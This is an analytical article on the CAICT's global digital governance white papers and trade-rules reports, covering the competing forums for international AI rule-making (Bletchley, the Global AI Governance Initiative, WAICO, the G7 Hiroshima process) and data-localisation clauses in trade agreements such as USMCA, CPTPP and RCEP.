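# The CAICT Policy and Economics Research Institute on global digital governance and international AI rules

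## The institute and its reports

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research body under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Two of its report series deal with the international rules of the digital economy. The Global Digital Governance White Papers cover the whole field, from internet access in poor countries to the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) and the movement of data across borders. A yearly report by CAICT's Policy and Economics Research Institute covers only trade agreements and their digital clauses, such as promises not to make foreign companies hand over their source code. Both series are in Chinese and cover other governments' rule-making as well as China's own, including the Global AI Governance Initiative, the statement of principles that China issued in October 2023.

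### CAICT and its route into policy

CAICT gives 1957 as its founding year in a profile on the website of GSA, an association of mobile equipment suppliers. It used to be called the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research, and people in the industry still sometimes used the old name in 2018, according to New America's *Profile* (2018). Besides advising on policy, CAICT tests and certifies equipment, helps write technical standards and sells consulting. In a paper for the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, China described CAICT as a think tank "directly under" the ministry, with an active role in the country's policies, laws and standards (ITU 2025).

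The most specific evidence about that role comes from CAICT's own guide to its products and services, *产品服务导册* (2021). In it, CAICT counts 17 national-level documents and 112 ministry documents since 2013 for which it led the supporting work on drafting. Nine of the 17 came from the State Council, China's cabinet, and eight from the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council. CAICT says it provided support for policies including the State Council's plan for AI development and the ministry's three-year action plan on AI. However, the guide is a sales brochure, and CAICT does not say in it what the support consisted of or how much of its drafting survived into the final texts.

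According to a New America profile, CAICT experts contributed to China's Cybersecurity Law and sat on working groups of TC260, the national committee for information security standards. CAICT was also among the organisations licensed to take part in security reviews of network products. The profile describes CAICT's white papers as partly a way for the ministry to claim a role in technologies that other agencies also want to steer. If so, a position in a white paper is stronger evidence of what the ministry's researchers think than of what the Chinese government as a whole has decided.

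Nearly all of this concerns domestic technical policy, and the record on international rules is much thinner. CAICT recently became a Sector Member of the ITU's development arm, a status that lets organisations other than governments take part, and it runs a training centre for the agency. CAICT's 2021 guide doesn't mention the institute, and none of its 38 service headings is for digital trade or international negotiations. The link to the ministry could let the institute influence international negotiations, but none of these accounts places its staff in a trade delegation or an intergovernmental expert group, or traces a Chinese negotiating position to one of its reports.

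CAICT's work has one visible overlap with official diplomacy. *China's Positions on Global Digital Governance*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in May 2023, names "unbalanced development, inadequate rules and inequitable order" as three faults in the digital field. CAICT's white paper came out seven months later and opens with the same three faults in the same order, so the timing doesn't suggest that CAICT was the source.

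### The report series

That white paper is CAICT's *全球数字治理白皮书* (Global Digital Governance White Paper) for 2023. It has the serial number 202322 and is dated December 2023. CAICT's *Collection of 2023 white papers* lists it with the same date, among more than twenty titles on subjects from 5G to brain-computer interfaces. In the foreword, CAICT writes that it has published the series for four consecutive years, which puts the first edition in 2020.

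The 2021 edition came out on 23 December 2021. *Published CAICT Global Digital Governance White Paper*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of governments' digital policies, outlines its contents. The edition covered the pandemic's effect on digital trade, the G7, the G20 and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies), and rules still being developed for AI, cross-border data, digital services taxes and digital currencies. The 2023 edition made AI safety central and added a long section on cooperation among developing countries, while the taxes and currencies no longer had their own sections. The only evidence here for the 2020 and 2022 editions is CAICT's count of four editions, which doesn't indicate their themes.

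It is unclear whether the series continued after 2023. No global digital governance white paper for 2024, 2025 or 2026 has turned up. CAICT's *Collection of 2024 white papers* (2024) doesn't include one, but it was last updated in September 2024. The 2021 and 2023 editions both appeared in December, so a 2024 edition published in the usual month would have come too late for the list. CAICT did continue its numbered reports. *中国数字经济发展研究报告* (2026), a study of China's digital economy, came out in March 2026 under a 2025 serial number.

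CAICT's *全球数字经贸规则年度观察报告* (2025), the Annual Observation Report on Global Digital Economic and Trade Rules, belongs to the other series. It is dated September 2025 and lists the Policy and Economics Research Institute as its author on the cover and the last page. The 2023 white paper lists only CAICT, and one of its footnotes credits a calculation to "the project team" without identifying the members. Neither report lists individual authors. The institute may well have written the white paper too, since the subjects overlap, but nothing in the text confirms it.

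### What CAICT means by global digital governance

In the 2023 white paper, CAICT defines global digital governance as a process in which parties agree on norms, rules, standards, procedures and enforcement mechanisms to solve global digital problems. Under this definition, the agreements shape what each party can expect of the others' conduct. CAICT sets three tasks for this process: correcting imbalances in development, guarding against the risks of new technology, and coordinating states so that they consult and cooperate.

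The first chapter covers the tasks in that order and gives evidence that each is urgent. On the imbalance, CAICT cites ITU figures showing that 4G networks cover 88% of the world's population but only 34% of people in low-income countries. On the risks, it notes that ChatGPT passed 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, which left regulators little time to prepare. On coordination, it reports that China's share of American imports of information and communications technology (ICT) goods fell from 53% in 2018 to 41%, and warns that "parallel systems" may form and make agreement on rules harder. The third argument is the weakest, because CAICT also reports that trade in ICT services between the two countries kept growing from 2018 to 2021, and a fall in goods trade after a round of tariffs is by itself little evidence of whether two governments can agree on data or AI.

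Chinese scholars differ on how broadly to define global digital governance. In *全球数字治理赤字*, an article from Fudan University on the "deficit" in global digital governance, Cai Cuihong and Li Yuhua (2024) quote CAICT's definition as an example of those that centre on solving problems. They compare it with a broader type that also includes cooperation for economic gain. Their own definition combines the two. It covers the institutions, rules and norms that parties reach by coordinating their positions on developing and using digital technology and on promoting the digital economy, as well as how these institutions operate. Unlike CAICT's definition, theirs also includes the ultimate goal of a digital world that is open, fair and free of hegemony.

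The difference matters most for trade and aid. A strict reading of CAICT's wording would leave out an agreement whose only purpose is to sell more software abroad. But the white paper's coverage is nearly as broad as the wider definition. It has several pages on development projects, including the 17 memoranda on a "Digital Silk Road" that China had signed by the end of 2022. These fit CAICT's definition because correcting imbalances in development is one of its three tasks.

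### Two models of rule-making

The white paper uses the standard names for the two sides of an old dispute over who gets to take part in this process. In the multilateral model, states negotiate and decide, usually by treaty or resolution. This model is based on the UN Charter's principle of the sovereign equality of states. In the multistakeholder model, companies, technical experts and civil society groups take part alongside governments. A typical example is the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting open to all of these groups, which produces discussion and recommendations but no binding decisions.

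Each model has a weakness. Governments have authority but often lack technical knowledge, and CAICT concedes that companies and experts have knowledge and practical ability that nobody else can supply. Open participation favours those with the money and staff to take part. CAICT observes that large American companies, consultancies and trade associations were especially active in the round tables of the UN's technology envoy. Cai and Li go further, arguing that big platforms both make the rules and are subject to them, and that governments ought to lead.

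CAICT reports that competition between the multistakeholder and intergovernmental models is growing, and cites its count of 24 UN bodies and forums for digital cooperation, 16 of which it classes as multistakeholder. This count makes the multistakeholder model look stronger than it is. Eight of the 16 are meetings organised by UN agencies, such as the AI for Good summit, and the General Assembly set up only three. CAICT classes the negotiations on a cybercrime convention and the talks on autonomous weapons as intergovernmental. Companies and experts can therefore take part in many UN digital meetings, but states still draft the treaties.

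### How CAICT compiles the reports

In both reports, CAICT's researchers combine official documents, news and other organisations' studies with counts from outside databases. They review the main powers' policies one at a time and end with an outlook. Neither report has a chapter on method, so readers have to work it out from footnotes and the source lines under the charts.

The number of agreements with clauses on digital cooperation, by year and region, comes from TAPED, a dataset on the digital provisions of trade agreements. Data on national measures come from Global Trade Alert in the 2023 white paper and from Digital Policy Alert in the 2025 trade rules report. The trade statistics come from the World Trade Organization (WTO) and those on internet access from the ITU. In the 2025 report, CAICT notes that the WTO regularly revises its whole database and that the report's figures are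 from the May 2025 version. Figures from different editions therefore can't simply be combined into one series.

CAICT used Global Trade Alert data to count 1,028 new or changed measures in 2022, spread over 708 laws and policies, and 952 in the first half of 2023. Of the 2022 measures, 84.3% concerned personal information, 43.5% data security and 19.6% cross-border data, with some measures in more than one group. These counts are useful for showing what regulators were working on, but they give a minor amendment the same weight as a sweeping statute. An increase from one year to the next can also come from either new regulation or more thorough recording by the database's staff.

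Another problem is what counts as a policy measure. Digital Policy Alert lists CAICT's 2021 white paper, a non-binding research publication, under cross-border data transfer regulation as an act "adopted" at the level of China's central government. In 2025, CAICT uses the same database to measure how active each country's digital policy is, but doesn't say whether it removed such entries first.

The most ambitious exercise in the 2025 report uses that measure to sort countries into four types, from leaders of international rule-making to followers. It also considers the size of a country's digital services trade, the number of digital agreements it has signed and how active its domestic policy is. CAICT says it chose 15 countries from the members of two Asia-Pacific trade pacts, the CPTPP and RCEP, but it discusses the United States and India among the results, and neither belongs to either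 pact. The report gives no thresholds for the types. It places China in the leading group with an average number of agreements and "considerable potential", which is a judgement about the future, although the table is supposed to measure countries' current positions.

This method can't show whether digital rules do any good, so CAICT draws on economists' work for that. One Chinese study it cites found that trade agreements with e-commerce clauses raised exports by 10.3% for high-income countries and 16.9% for emerging economies. The reviews of national policy are handy summaries of what each government has announced, but their tone varies by country. The 2023 white paper describes the United States as pursuing an order built on its own values and interests, and presents China's new measures as signs of a system that keeps improving itself. The outlooks that follow project these trends and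 the diplomatic calendar forward without giving probabilities, and they rest more on judgement than on the counts.

Desk research is also prone to error, and some mistakes in the 2023 white paper are easy to spot. CAICT dates the UN's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation to 2021 on one page and to 2019 on the next, but the Secretary-General presented it in 2020. The paper says the European Parliament made the July 2023 decision on data transfers to the United States, which was in fact adopted by the European Commission. It also reports that the drug company Insilico Medicine synthesised 80 compounds in 18 months on a research budget of less than 300 US dollars, which is surely far too low and probably a misprint.

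## Who should make global AI rules

### CAICT's case for wider forums

In the AI chapter of its 2023 white paper, CAICT cites Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, who wrote that AI enables every part of human life rather than being an industry or a single product. CAICT infers that the risks are also systemic and international, so no country can contain them by regulating one sector at home. It identifies four kinds of risk. First, large models produce false content and develop abilities that nobody planned. Second, they need less and less skill to use, so more people can misuse them. Third, AI could in the long run replace human labour, and even human knowledge and ideas. Fourth, armies can use the technology, above all in lethal autonomous weapons.

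Governments have responded to these risks in different ways. The white paper gives a short label to each of seven national or regional approaches, and CAICT discussed five of them again in a January 2026 report on AI safety governance.

| | December 2023 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | One law across all sectors, with duties that depend on risk | Staged application, with a proposal to delay full effect until as late as 2028 |
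| United States | Cautious regulation that leaves room for innovation | Federal deregulation, with new state laws in California and New York |
| United Kingdom | General principles that each sector's regulator applies | Flexible rules, with innovation and security on parallel tracks |
| China | "Small, quick and flexible" rules that balance safety and development | Algorithm filing, security assessments and enforcement campaigns |
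| Singapore | Certification, through a testing toolkit called AI Verify | Light-touch regulation, with testing as the main tool |
| India | A turn from non-intervention to active regulation | Not covered |
| ASEAN (the Association of Southeast Asian Nations) | Flexible, "business-friendly" regional guidance that doesn't bind members | Not covered |

In 2023 CAICT left open whether such different systems could ever work together or produce a global consensus, but it plainly preferred an inclusive process for writing the rules. It cited UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who warned the 2023 BRICS summit against divergent AI strategies and conflicting security frameworks. (BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.) The foreword says that whether digital governance can move from "small circles" to equality and inclusion depends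 on what the parties choose. CAICT stopped short of saying that exclusive groups can't write good rules.

The white paper therefore welcomes the 2023 enlargement of the G20, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a Eurasian security and economic group. According to CAICT, the larger groups gave underrepresented developing countries more say. It adds that these countries had put forward more digital proposals at the UN each year for five years. However, CAICT names no AI rule produced by the enlarged groups, and the BRICS working group on AI had yet to start.

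The count of 24 UN digital bodies, 16 of them multistakeholder, is CAICT's main evidence that the two models of rule-making increasingly compete. However, the same paper's outlook puts the number of UN mechanisms for digital governance at more than 40 without explaining the difference, so the multistakeholder share depends heavily on what one counts.

In CAICT's best example, the two models mix more than they compete. When India chaired the G20 in 2023, its government chose the priorities for the digital talks, including "digital public infrastructure" (shared systems such as digital identity and payments). It then invited companies, industry alliances and international organisations to supply cases and help with the drafts. CAICT describes this as a way for India to promote its own concept with outside help, and a government that can do this has little reason to choose between the models.

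### Where China appears in the story

CAICT, a Chinese ministry's think tank, centres its AI chapter on two events rather than on China's own proposal. The first is the Bletchley Declaration, which came out of the AI Safety Summit in Britain on 1–2 November 2023. Its 29 signatories, including China, the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, agreed to build a shared understanding of AI safety risks and to set up a research network on the most advanced systems. The second is Xi Jinping and Joe Biden's meeting in San Francisco two weeks later, where they agreed to start talks on AI between their governments. CAICT presents both events under a heading about consensus among major powers, and predicts that the understanding between China and the United States will strongly advance global AI governance.

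The Global AI Governance Initiative appears once, sixteen pages later, in a survey of how governments coordinate their foreign digital policies. CAICT cites it and two other documents from the Belt and Road Forum as a sign that China is getting better at setting international agendas, but doesn't describe what the initiative contains.

Part of the reason may be timing, since both November events were recent when the white paper came out. But the choice fits poorly with the case for wide forums, because neither of the events CAICT treats as a breakthrough was open to all states, and one had only two participants.

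### The Initiative and what China built on it

Xi announced the Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, and China's UN ambassador forwarded it to Guterres five days later, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The official text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), addresses sovereignty early. Under it, countries that supply AI to others must respect the recipients' sovereignty and strictly follow their laws. All countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. The text opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. That wording fits American controls on chip exports, though the text names no country.

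On safety, the Initiative calls for tests based on levels of risk, AI that always remains under human control, and caution in military uses. It also calls for decisions by consensus and encourages "multiple stakeholders" to take part. It supports discussions within the UN framework on establishing an international institution to govern AI.

Together, sovereignty and consensus protect weak states from rules that strong ones write for them. They also let any government block a rule it dislikes, including the government whose conduct the rule is meant to restrain.

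China's next step was more practical. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, has 13 points on matters such as computing power, open-source software, shared datasets and energy use. It proposes joint laboratories and platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments. Under the plan, the UN would be the "main channel", and the last point calls for an inclusive multistakeholder model. The plan drops the Initiative's attack on exclusive groups. However, it has no deadlines, budget or duty to report, so it would be hard to tell whether anyone had carried it out. The 2026 conference produced two more plans, one on AI cooperation and development and one on ethics, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

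The third step was an organisation, which Premier Li Qiang proposed at the 2025 conference. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). More countries signed on 31 July, including Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

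SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, lists 37 WAICO members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not India or any G7 or EU country. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population estimate is high, since the 37 countries together have about two-fifths of the world's people. China alone accounts for more than 40% of the members' combined population.

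Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains how WAICO is supposed to work. Its members sit on a Council, which has a quorum of two-thirds and tries to decide by consensus. If it can't, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, which departs from the Initiative's preference for consensus. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its tasks include matching countries that need AI services with suppliers, building capacity, and coordinating development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

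The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, but it is unclear whether three states have ratified it. According to SESEC, WAICO was still settling its leadership after the signing. The 37 "members" are therefore better described as signatories for now.

The Initiative had backed talks on an institution inside the UN system, but Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent body outside it. As late as November 2024, CAICT and 14 other Chinese institutions used the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance* to call for a governance body under the UN. In 2025 the BRICS leaders rejected fragmentation and duplication in AI governance, according to Yao's *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026), but several BRICS members helped found WAICO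 a year later.

Chinese officials can point out that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter and that supporting the UN is one of its stated priorities. Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Whether WAICO will support the UN or compete with it depends on how it uses its work on standards. Magliveras argues that if WAICO produced binding principles, the UN could hardly leave them out of its own discussions.

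### What CAICT wrote later

CAICT's later publications don't follow this diplomacy closely. The 2024 joint report had repeated the official line almost in full. It put sovereignty first among its principles, called the UN the main channel, and criticised "some countries" for drawing ideological lines and building exclusive blocs. The 2025 trade rules report, which is mostly about treaties, cites the Paris AI summit declaration as a sign of wide support.

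By January 2026 CAICT's tone had changed. It describes international cooperation as having many centres, and lists the UN's new AI mechanisms alongside an OECD framework for reporting AI incidents and an SCO statement on AI. It also covers scientists' meetings, such as one in Shanghai in July 2025 where Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others called for red lines on AI behaviour. Its survey of international cooperation contains no complaint about small circles and omits the Action Plan and the proposal for WAICO, both about six months old at the time. CAICT mentions the Initiative in a passage on company risk management, because the Initiative calls for tests based on levels of risk.

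The 2026 report suggests that CAICT's AI specialists find the OECD's work useful, whatever Chinese diplomats think of groups of rich countries. It isn't enough to show a change of policy, because CAICT wrote it for companies that need to make their AI systems safe and gave international cooperation only about two pages.

### The case for like-minded groups

Supporters of the G7 and the OECD can first argue that these bodies act quickly. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process produced international principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023, about five months after it began. CAICT acknowledges that the G7's digital cooperation had clearly sped up. By contrast, states negotiating on autonomous weapons under a UN convention agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019, but CAICT reports slow progress since then.

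Governments that already agree on privacy, free expression and independent courts can also write these into a text, whereas a forum that needs every government's consent has to drop or blur them. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed a treaty of this kind in September 2024, from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. DW's *US, UK, EU sign international AI treaty* (2024) reports that Council officials described it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Countries elsewhere may join.

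Such groups can also grow. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group is a wider circle of governments around the G7 process. Its action plan for 2026 includes workshops that the OECD runs with Japan and Thailand. This lets countries that did not help write the code learn to use it and decide later whether to adopt it.

The Chinese reply focuses on the countries that have to live with the rules. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) states that "international governance should not be replaced by small-circle governance". A standard that begins among rich countries can spread through their companies and markets to countries that had no say in it. The 2024 joint report adds that developing countries have less influence partly because most lack leading AI companies. Inviting them to join a finished text does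 little to change this.

This is a good argument about fairness, but it doesn't show that a wider forum would do the job better. The stronger practical objection to the like-minded groups is that their quickest results were voluntary. The binding treaty has been slow, and Magliveras wrote in August 2026 that no state had ratified it. WAICO may be open to every state, but so far it too is a group of the willing. India's World, a foreign policy magazine, notes that no Western-aligned country is among WAICO's founders and that none is likely to join.

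### Companies, experts and state control

The argument for the multistakeholder model is that private companies build the most capable AI systems, and that their staff and outside researchers know most about how these systems fail. The Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences report, which CAICT co-sponsored, calls large technology companies "the main players in formulating and implementing global AI rules".

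CAICT's own work also suggests that companies can accept duties without waiting for a treaty. In December 2024 it published a set of AI safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed, and 18 had disclosed what they were doing about matters such as risk management and data security. CAICT compares these commitments with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a British-backed set of promises that 20 developers had signed by September 2025.

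The model also has a political advantage. When only governments negotiate, they can agree on rules that increase their own control over information, and no one at the talks has a reason to object. The Initiative opposes the use of AI to spread disinformation or to interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". Few would defend disinformation, but a government could use the clause on interference against a foreign chatbot that answers questions about its political system. If civil society groups took part in the talks, they could at least ask for narrower wording.

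The 2026 paper from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for "the leading role of the government and participation of all stakeholders", and warns that private-sector governance shouldn't replace state governance. Companies answer to their owners, and the biggest companies come from a handful of countries.

The disagreement is therefore over who decides. Magliveras explains that under WAICO's agreement, companies and individuals may give money if the Council approves and the gift doesn't distort the organisation's purposes, but only states can vote. SESEC mentions observer seats for non-member states and intergovernmental organisations, but not for companies or campaign groups. Working groups could still bring in experts, but the Council would choose whether to listen to them. These rules protect WAICO from capture by companies but don't limit the power of its member governments.

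### The American refusal and the Paris declaration

The United States used to take part in most of these efforts. Under Biden it signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Council of Europe treaty. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he cancelled Biden's main order on AI and moved towards deregulation. Yao describes this change as part of a wider Western turn from safety to competition. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to gain centralised control over AI.

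There are serious arguments for this position. AI changes faster than governments can negotiate, so a global body could lock in rules for systems that nobody uses any more. Countries that would not bear the consequences could vote for rules that slow research in the countries that lead the field. Governments that practise surveillance and censorship would also have a say in the rules on both. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports cooperation among like-minded countries, but criticises many international efforts, including some at the OECD and the G7, for favouring burdensome rules or vague codes of conduct.

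China's position paper responds that countries should not treat everything as a security matter or pursue "hegemony" in the name of national priorities. Guterres made a similar point in Shanghai, without naming anyone, when he said that every nation needed a seat at the table. Neither reply addresses the worry about outdated rules. A more practical answer is that staying away doesn't stop others from writing rules that American companies may later have to follow abroad.

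The declaration of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 called for inclusive and sustainable AI, and China signed it. The 2025 trade rules report gives the number of signatories as 61 but doesn't mention that the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. When CAICT mentioned the summit again in January 2026, it noted only that the hosts had changed the name from a "safety" to an "action" summit, which it took as a sign of pragmatism.

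The Paris summit statement had 61 signatories, about twice as many as the Bletchley declaration. However, the United States, which has the most prominent AI developers, and the United Kingdom, which hosted the first summit, did not sign. Agreement on safety had arguably shrunk since 2023, even though the number of signatories had grown.

### Wide membership or shared commitments

The dispute over forums is about what makes a rule effective. China and CAICT hold that a rule has authority when the countries it affects helped write it. Supporters of the G7 and the Council of Europe care more about whether the parties understand their promises the same way and are willing to keep them. Many governments avoid choosing between the forums. Japan, which chaired the G7 when the Hiroshima process began, also sent a vice-minister to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, according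 to the Japanese foreign ministry's *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs ONISHI's attendance at the Global Dialogue* (2026).

Who should make the rules probably depends on the subject. Wide membership matters most for technical standards, training and access to AI, because a standard is useful only where people adopt it. WAICO could do well in these areas, although SESEC points out that most WAICO members have limited technical capabilities and asks whether they would end up adopting standards led by China.

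Rules that restrain governments or developers also need someone to check compliance. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argues for a treaty body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could harmonise safety standards and monitor whether states follow them. Neither camp provides for such monitoring. WAICO's listed functions cover only coordination and sharing, and the Hiroshima group's action plan is voluntary.

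The safety of the most capable models is a different problem because so few countries build them. A rule on dangerous capabilities would have little effect without both the United States and China, no matter how many other countries signed it or how closely their values matched. WAICO does not include the United States, and the G7 does not include China. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration and took part in the San Francisco meeting. CAICT puts those two events at the centre of its AI chapter, and that emphasis suits this problem better than its argument for larger forums does.

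## Cross-border data and digital trade agreements

CAICT's 2025 trade rules report examines how many trade agreements deal with digital matters, how strict their clauses are and how AI is changing them. The AI summits and initiatives of recent years have mostly produced declarations. Trade agreements can be more binding, because a government that breaks one may have to defend itself before a panel and face retaliation.

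### Counts and soft rules

CAICT counts 138 free trade agreements with digital rules as of September 2025. They cover more than 110 countries and make up about 37% of all free trade agreements. Seventeen trade and economic agreements have clauses on AI.

The first figure is hard to reconcile with the same report's regional count of agreements with digital cooperation clauses. CAICT counts 109 that link different regions, 33 within Asia, 27 within the Americas, 13 within Europe and one within Africa. The total is 183, even though cooperation is only one kind of digital rule. CAICT doesn't explain the gap, but part of it may come from deals that aren't free trade agreements, such as the EU's digital partnerships with Japan and South Korea.

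Many of the clauses are soft rules, which encourage conduct without binding anyone. Using data from APEC, a forum of Asia-Pacific economies, CAICT finds that only two of 13 core digital topics are purely binding. One is duty-free treatment of electronic transmissions. The other is market access and national treatment for ICT services, which means letting foreign suppliers in and treating them no worse than domestic ones. The other 11 all contain some cooperative wording but can also include binding rules. For example, an agreement can ban data localisation in one paragraph and promise an exchange of experience in the next.

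CAICT considers soft commitments an advantage. A clause that only asks governments to "endeavour" to do something doesn't force them to change their laws, so countries with few regulators and little digital industry can join. Governments that disagree on some issues can quickly record the points they agree on and make the text binding later.

A promise to try doesn't commit a country to any result. The 2025 UK–India agreement, for example, requires each side to publish the circumstances in which its law doesn't accept electronic contracts, and to review them "with a view to reducing them over time". According to a footnote in *Digital Trade* (India's Department of Commerce, 2025), the review doesn't have to lead to any reduction. Companies can therefore find out when electronic contracts aren't accepted, but can't count on those restrictions being removed.

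Agreements can also include poorer states by giving them more time to comply, rather than by softening the wording. RCEP gives Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar five years before its main data rules apply to them, with three more if necessary, and Vietnam gets five. The African Continental Free Trade Area's digital protocol also has a five-year transition, along with exceptions that let members keep some existing measures. A delay gives a government time to prepare and its partners a firm date. This suits rules that a country accepts but can't yet carry out, but it doesn't resolve disagreements about the rules themselves, such as those governments have over data.

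### Three positions on data

The older American template, used in the USMCA and the US–Japan Digital Trade Agreement, lets data cross borders freely unless a government can justify a restriction. Under the US–Japan text, which appears in the NUS Centre for International Law's *Selected provisions* (2023), a restriction must be necessary for a legitimate public policy objective. It also must not put a foreign company at a competitive disadvantage by treating transfers differently solely because they cross a border.

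The best case for this position is economic. *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, points out that cloud computing, logistics and finance all depend on moving data, and that localisation forces companies to use local infrastructure. Small exporters suffer most because they can't pay for servers in every market. CAICT cites OECD estimates that stopping all data flows worldwide would cut global GDP by 4.5% and exports by 8.5%, while opening up in all countries with safeguards would raise GDP by 1.77% and exports by 3.6%. These estimates are a strong argument against closure, but their best outcome includes safeguards, so they support the EU's position at least as well as the American one.

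On 25 October 2023 the United States retreated from the template at the WTO, dropping its demands for free data flows, a ban on data localisation and limits on governments' access to source code. CAICT explained at the time that Washington wanted to leave Congress room to regulate large technology companies, and saw the decision as confirming that American data policy had already changed. The 2025 report doesn't mention the withdrawal and still presents the United States as the champion of free data flows.

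That has some basis, because the withdrawal didn't affect existing treaties. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026) found no legally effective change to the USMCA's digital rules as of 18 October 2026. The United States also kept pursuing data access in bilateral deals. CAICT reports that Indonesia agreed in 2025 to recognise American data protection as adequate, so that companies could send personal data to the United States.

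The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows companies to export personal data to a country whose protection the European Commission has found adequate, or to a company that accepts approved contract terms or binding internal rules. The EU sets these conditions in part because its Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees the protection of personal data. According to an article from the Japan Economic Foundation, a trade agreement would be the wrong place to restrict such a right because it serves economic interests. The conditions are also meant to stop companies from escaping EU protection by processing data abroad.

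CAICT describes the EU's conditions as privacy barriers. This is fair to the extent that the EU alone decides which countries' data protection is adequate, and exporters in other countries must accept its decision. However, the EU also bans data localisation in its recent agreements, and it would have little reason to do so if privacy were merely an excuse for protectionism.

China and India want the freedom to restrict data for security and development reasons. CAICT says they keep this freedom "within frameworks such as RCEP", although India isn't a member of RCEP. Kelsey (2022), in *Opportunities and Challenges for ASEAN and East Asia*, makes the best case for this position. She argues that governments need flexibility while technology is changing quickly, and prefers RCEP's reliance on dialogue to obligations that other states can enforce. A country that signs strict rules before it has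 a data regulator may give up powers it later needs. Some localisation policies also have ordinary aims. In 2023 CAICT looked at 92 localisation policies in an OECD list and found that many covered business, public-sector or payment data, for purposes such as network security and preventing money laundering.

Governments can pass off protectionism as security. *The Digital Decide*, a work on WTO digital trade rules, describes localisation under RCEP as "self-judging" and argues that a WTO agreement should avoid this result. Storing data domestically doesn't necessarily make it safer, since attackers can reach a badly run local server as easily as a foreign one.

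### A local storage rule for AI training data

Suppose a country requires every company that trains AI on data collected there to keep that data on servers inside the country, but allows them to send copies abroad. A foreign company objects, and its government looks for a treaty to invoke. The data must be commercial, because all four agreements below exclude information that governments hold. The second column of the table gives CAICT's summary of each agreement's position on data localisation, and the other two columns come from the treaties.

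| | CAICT's summary | Exceptions in the treaty | Can the case go to a panel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| USMCA | Clearly banned, with very few exceptions | None in the article, but general and security exceptions elsewhere | Yes |
| CPTPP | Banned, with broad public policy exceptions | Public policy, if the restriction goes no further than required | Yes |
| RCEP | Banned in principle, with national security exceptions | Public policy and security, with the restricting state judging what is necessary | No |
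| DEPA | Should be banned, except for the public interest | Same wording as CPTPP | No |

The storage rule is hardest to defend under the USMCA. In Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, the treaty's Canadian name, Article 19.12 bans localisation in a single sentence with no exception. The article on data transfers has a public policy exception. Oddly, the treaty therefore gives a government an express defence for stopping data from leaving the country, but none for the milder requirement that a copy be kept there.

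CAICT's claim of "very few exceptions" holds only for the article itself. The USMCA's Chapter 32, *Exceptions and General Provisions* (International Trade Administration, 2023), applies some of the WTO's general exceptions for services to the digital chapter and lets a party take measures that "it considers necessary" for its essential security. A party could therefore argue that foreign access to its training data threatens national security, and a panel would have little room to disagree. *The USMCA Review (If the USMCA Survives!) Needs To Address the National Security Loophole* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2025) similarly argues that Canada and Mexico have little recourse when Washington cites national security to justify tariffs.

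Under CPTPP, the country would first have to name a legitimate objective, such as letting inspectors check training data for illegal material. It would then need evidence that the rule wasn't arbitrary discrimination or disguised protection, and that it restricted companies no more than the objective required. A complainant could argue that guaranteed remote access would serve the inspectors just as well. If that were true, the storage rule would probably fail. CAICT is right that the exception covers many purposes, but calling it "broad" omits the second test, which is the one a government is most likely to fail.

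RCEP is far more permissive. Article 12.14, in DFAT's *Electronic Commerce*, bans localisation but allows measures that a state considers necessary for public policy, and a footnote leaves that judgement to the state. Other parties may not dispute a security measure at all. A public policy measure still must not be arbitrary discrimination or disguised protection, but Article 12.17 excludes the whole chapter from dispute settlement. A complaining government could only ask for consultations and then go to a joint committee, and the measure would stay in force. CAICT mentions only the security exception in its table entry on localisation, which makes RCEP look stricter than it is.

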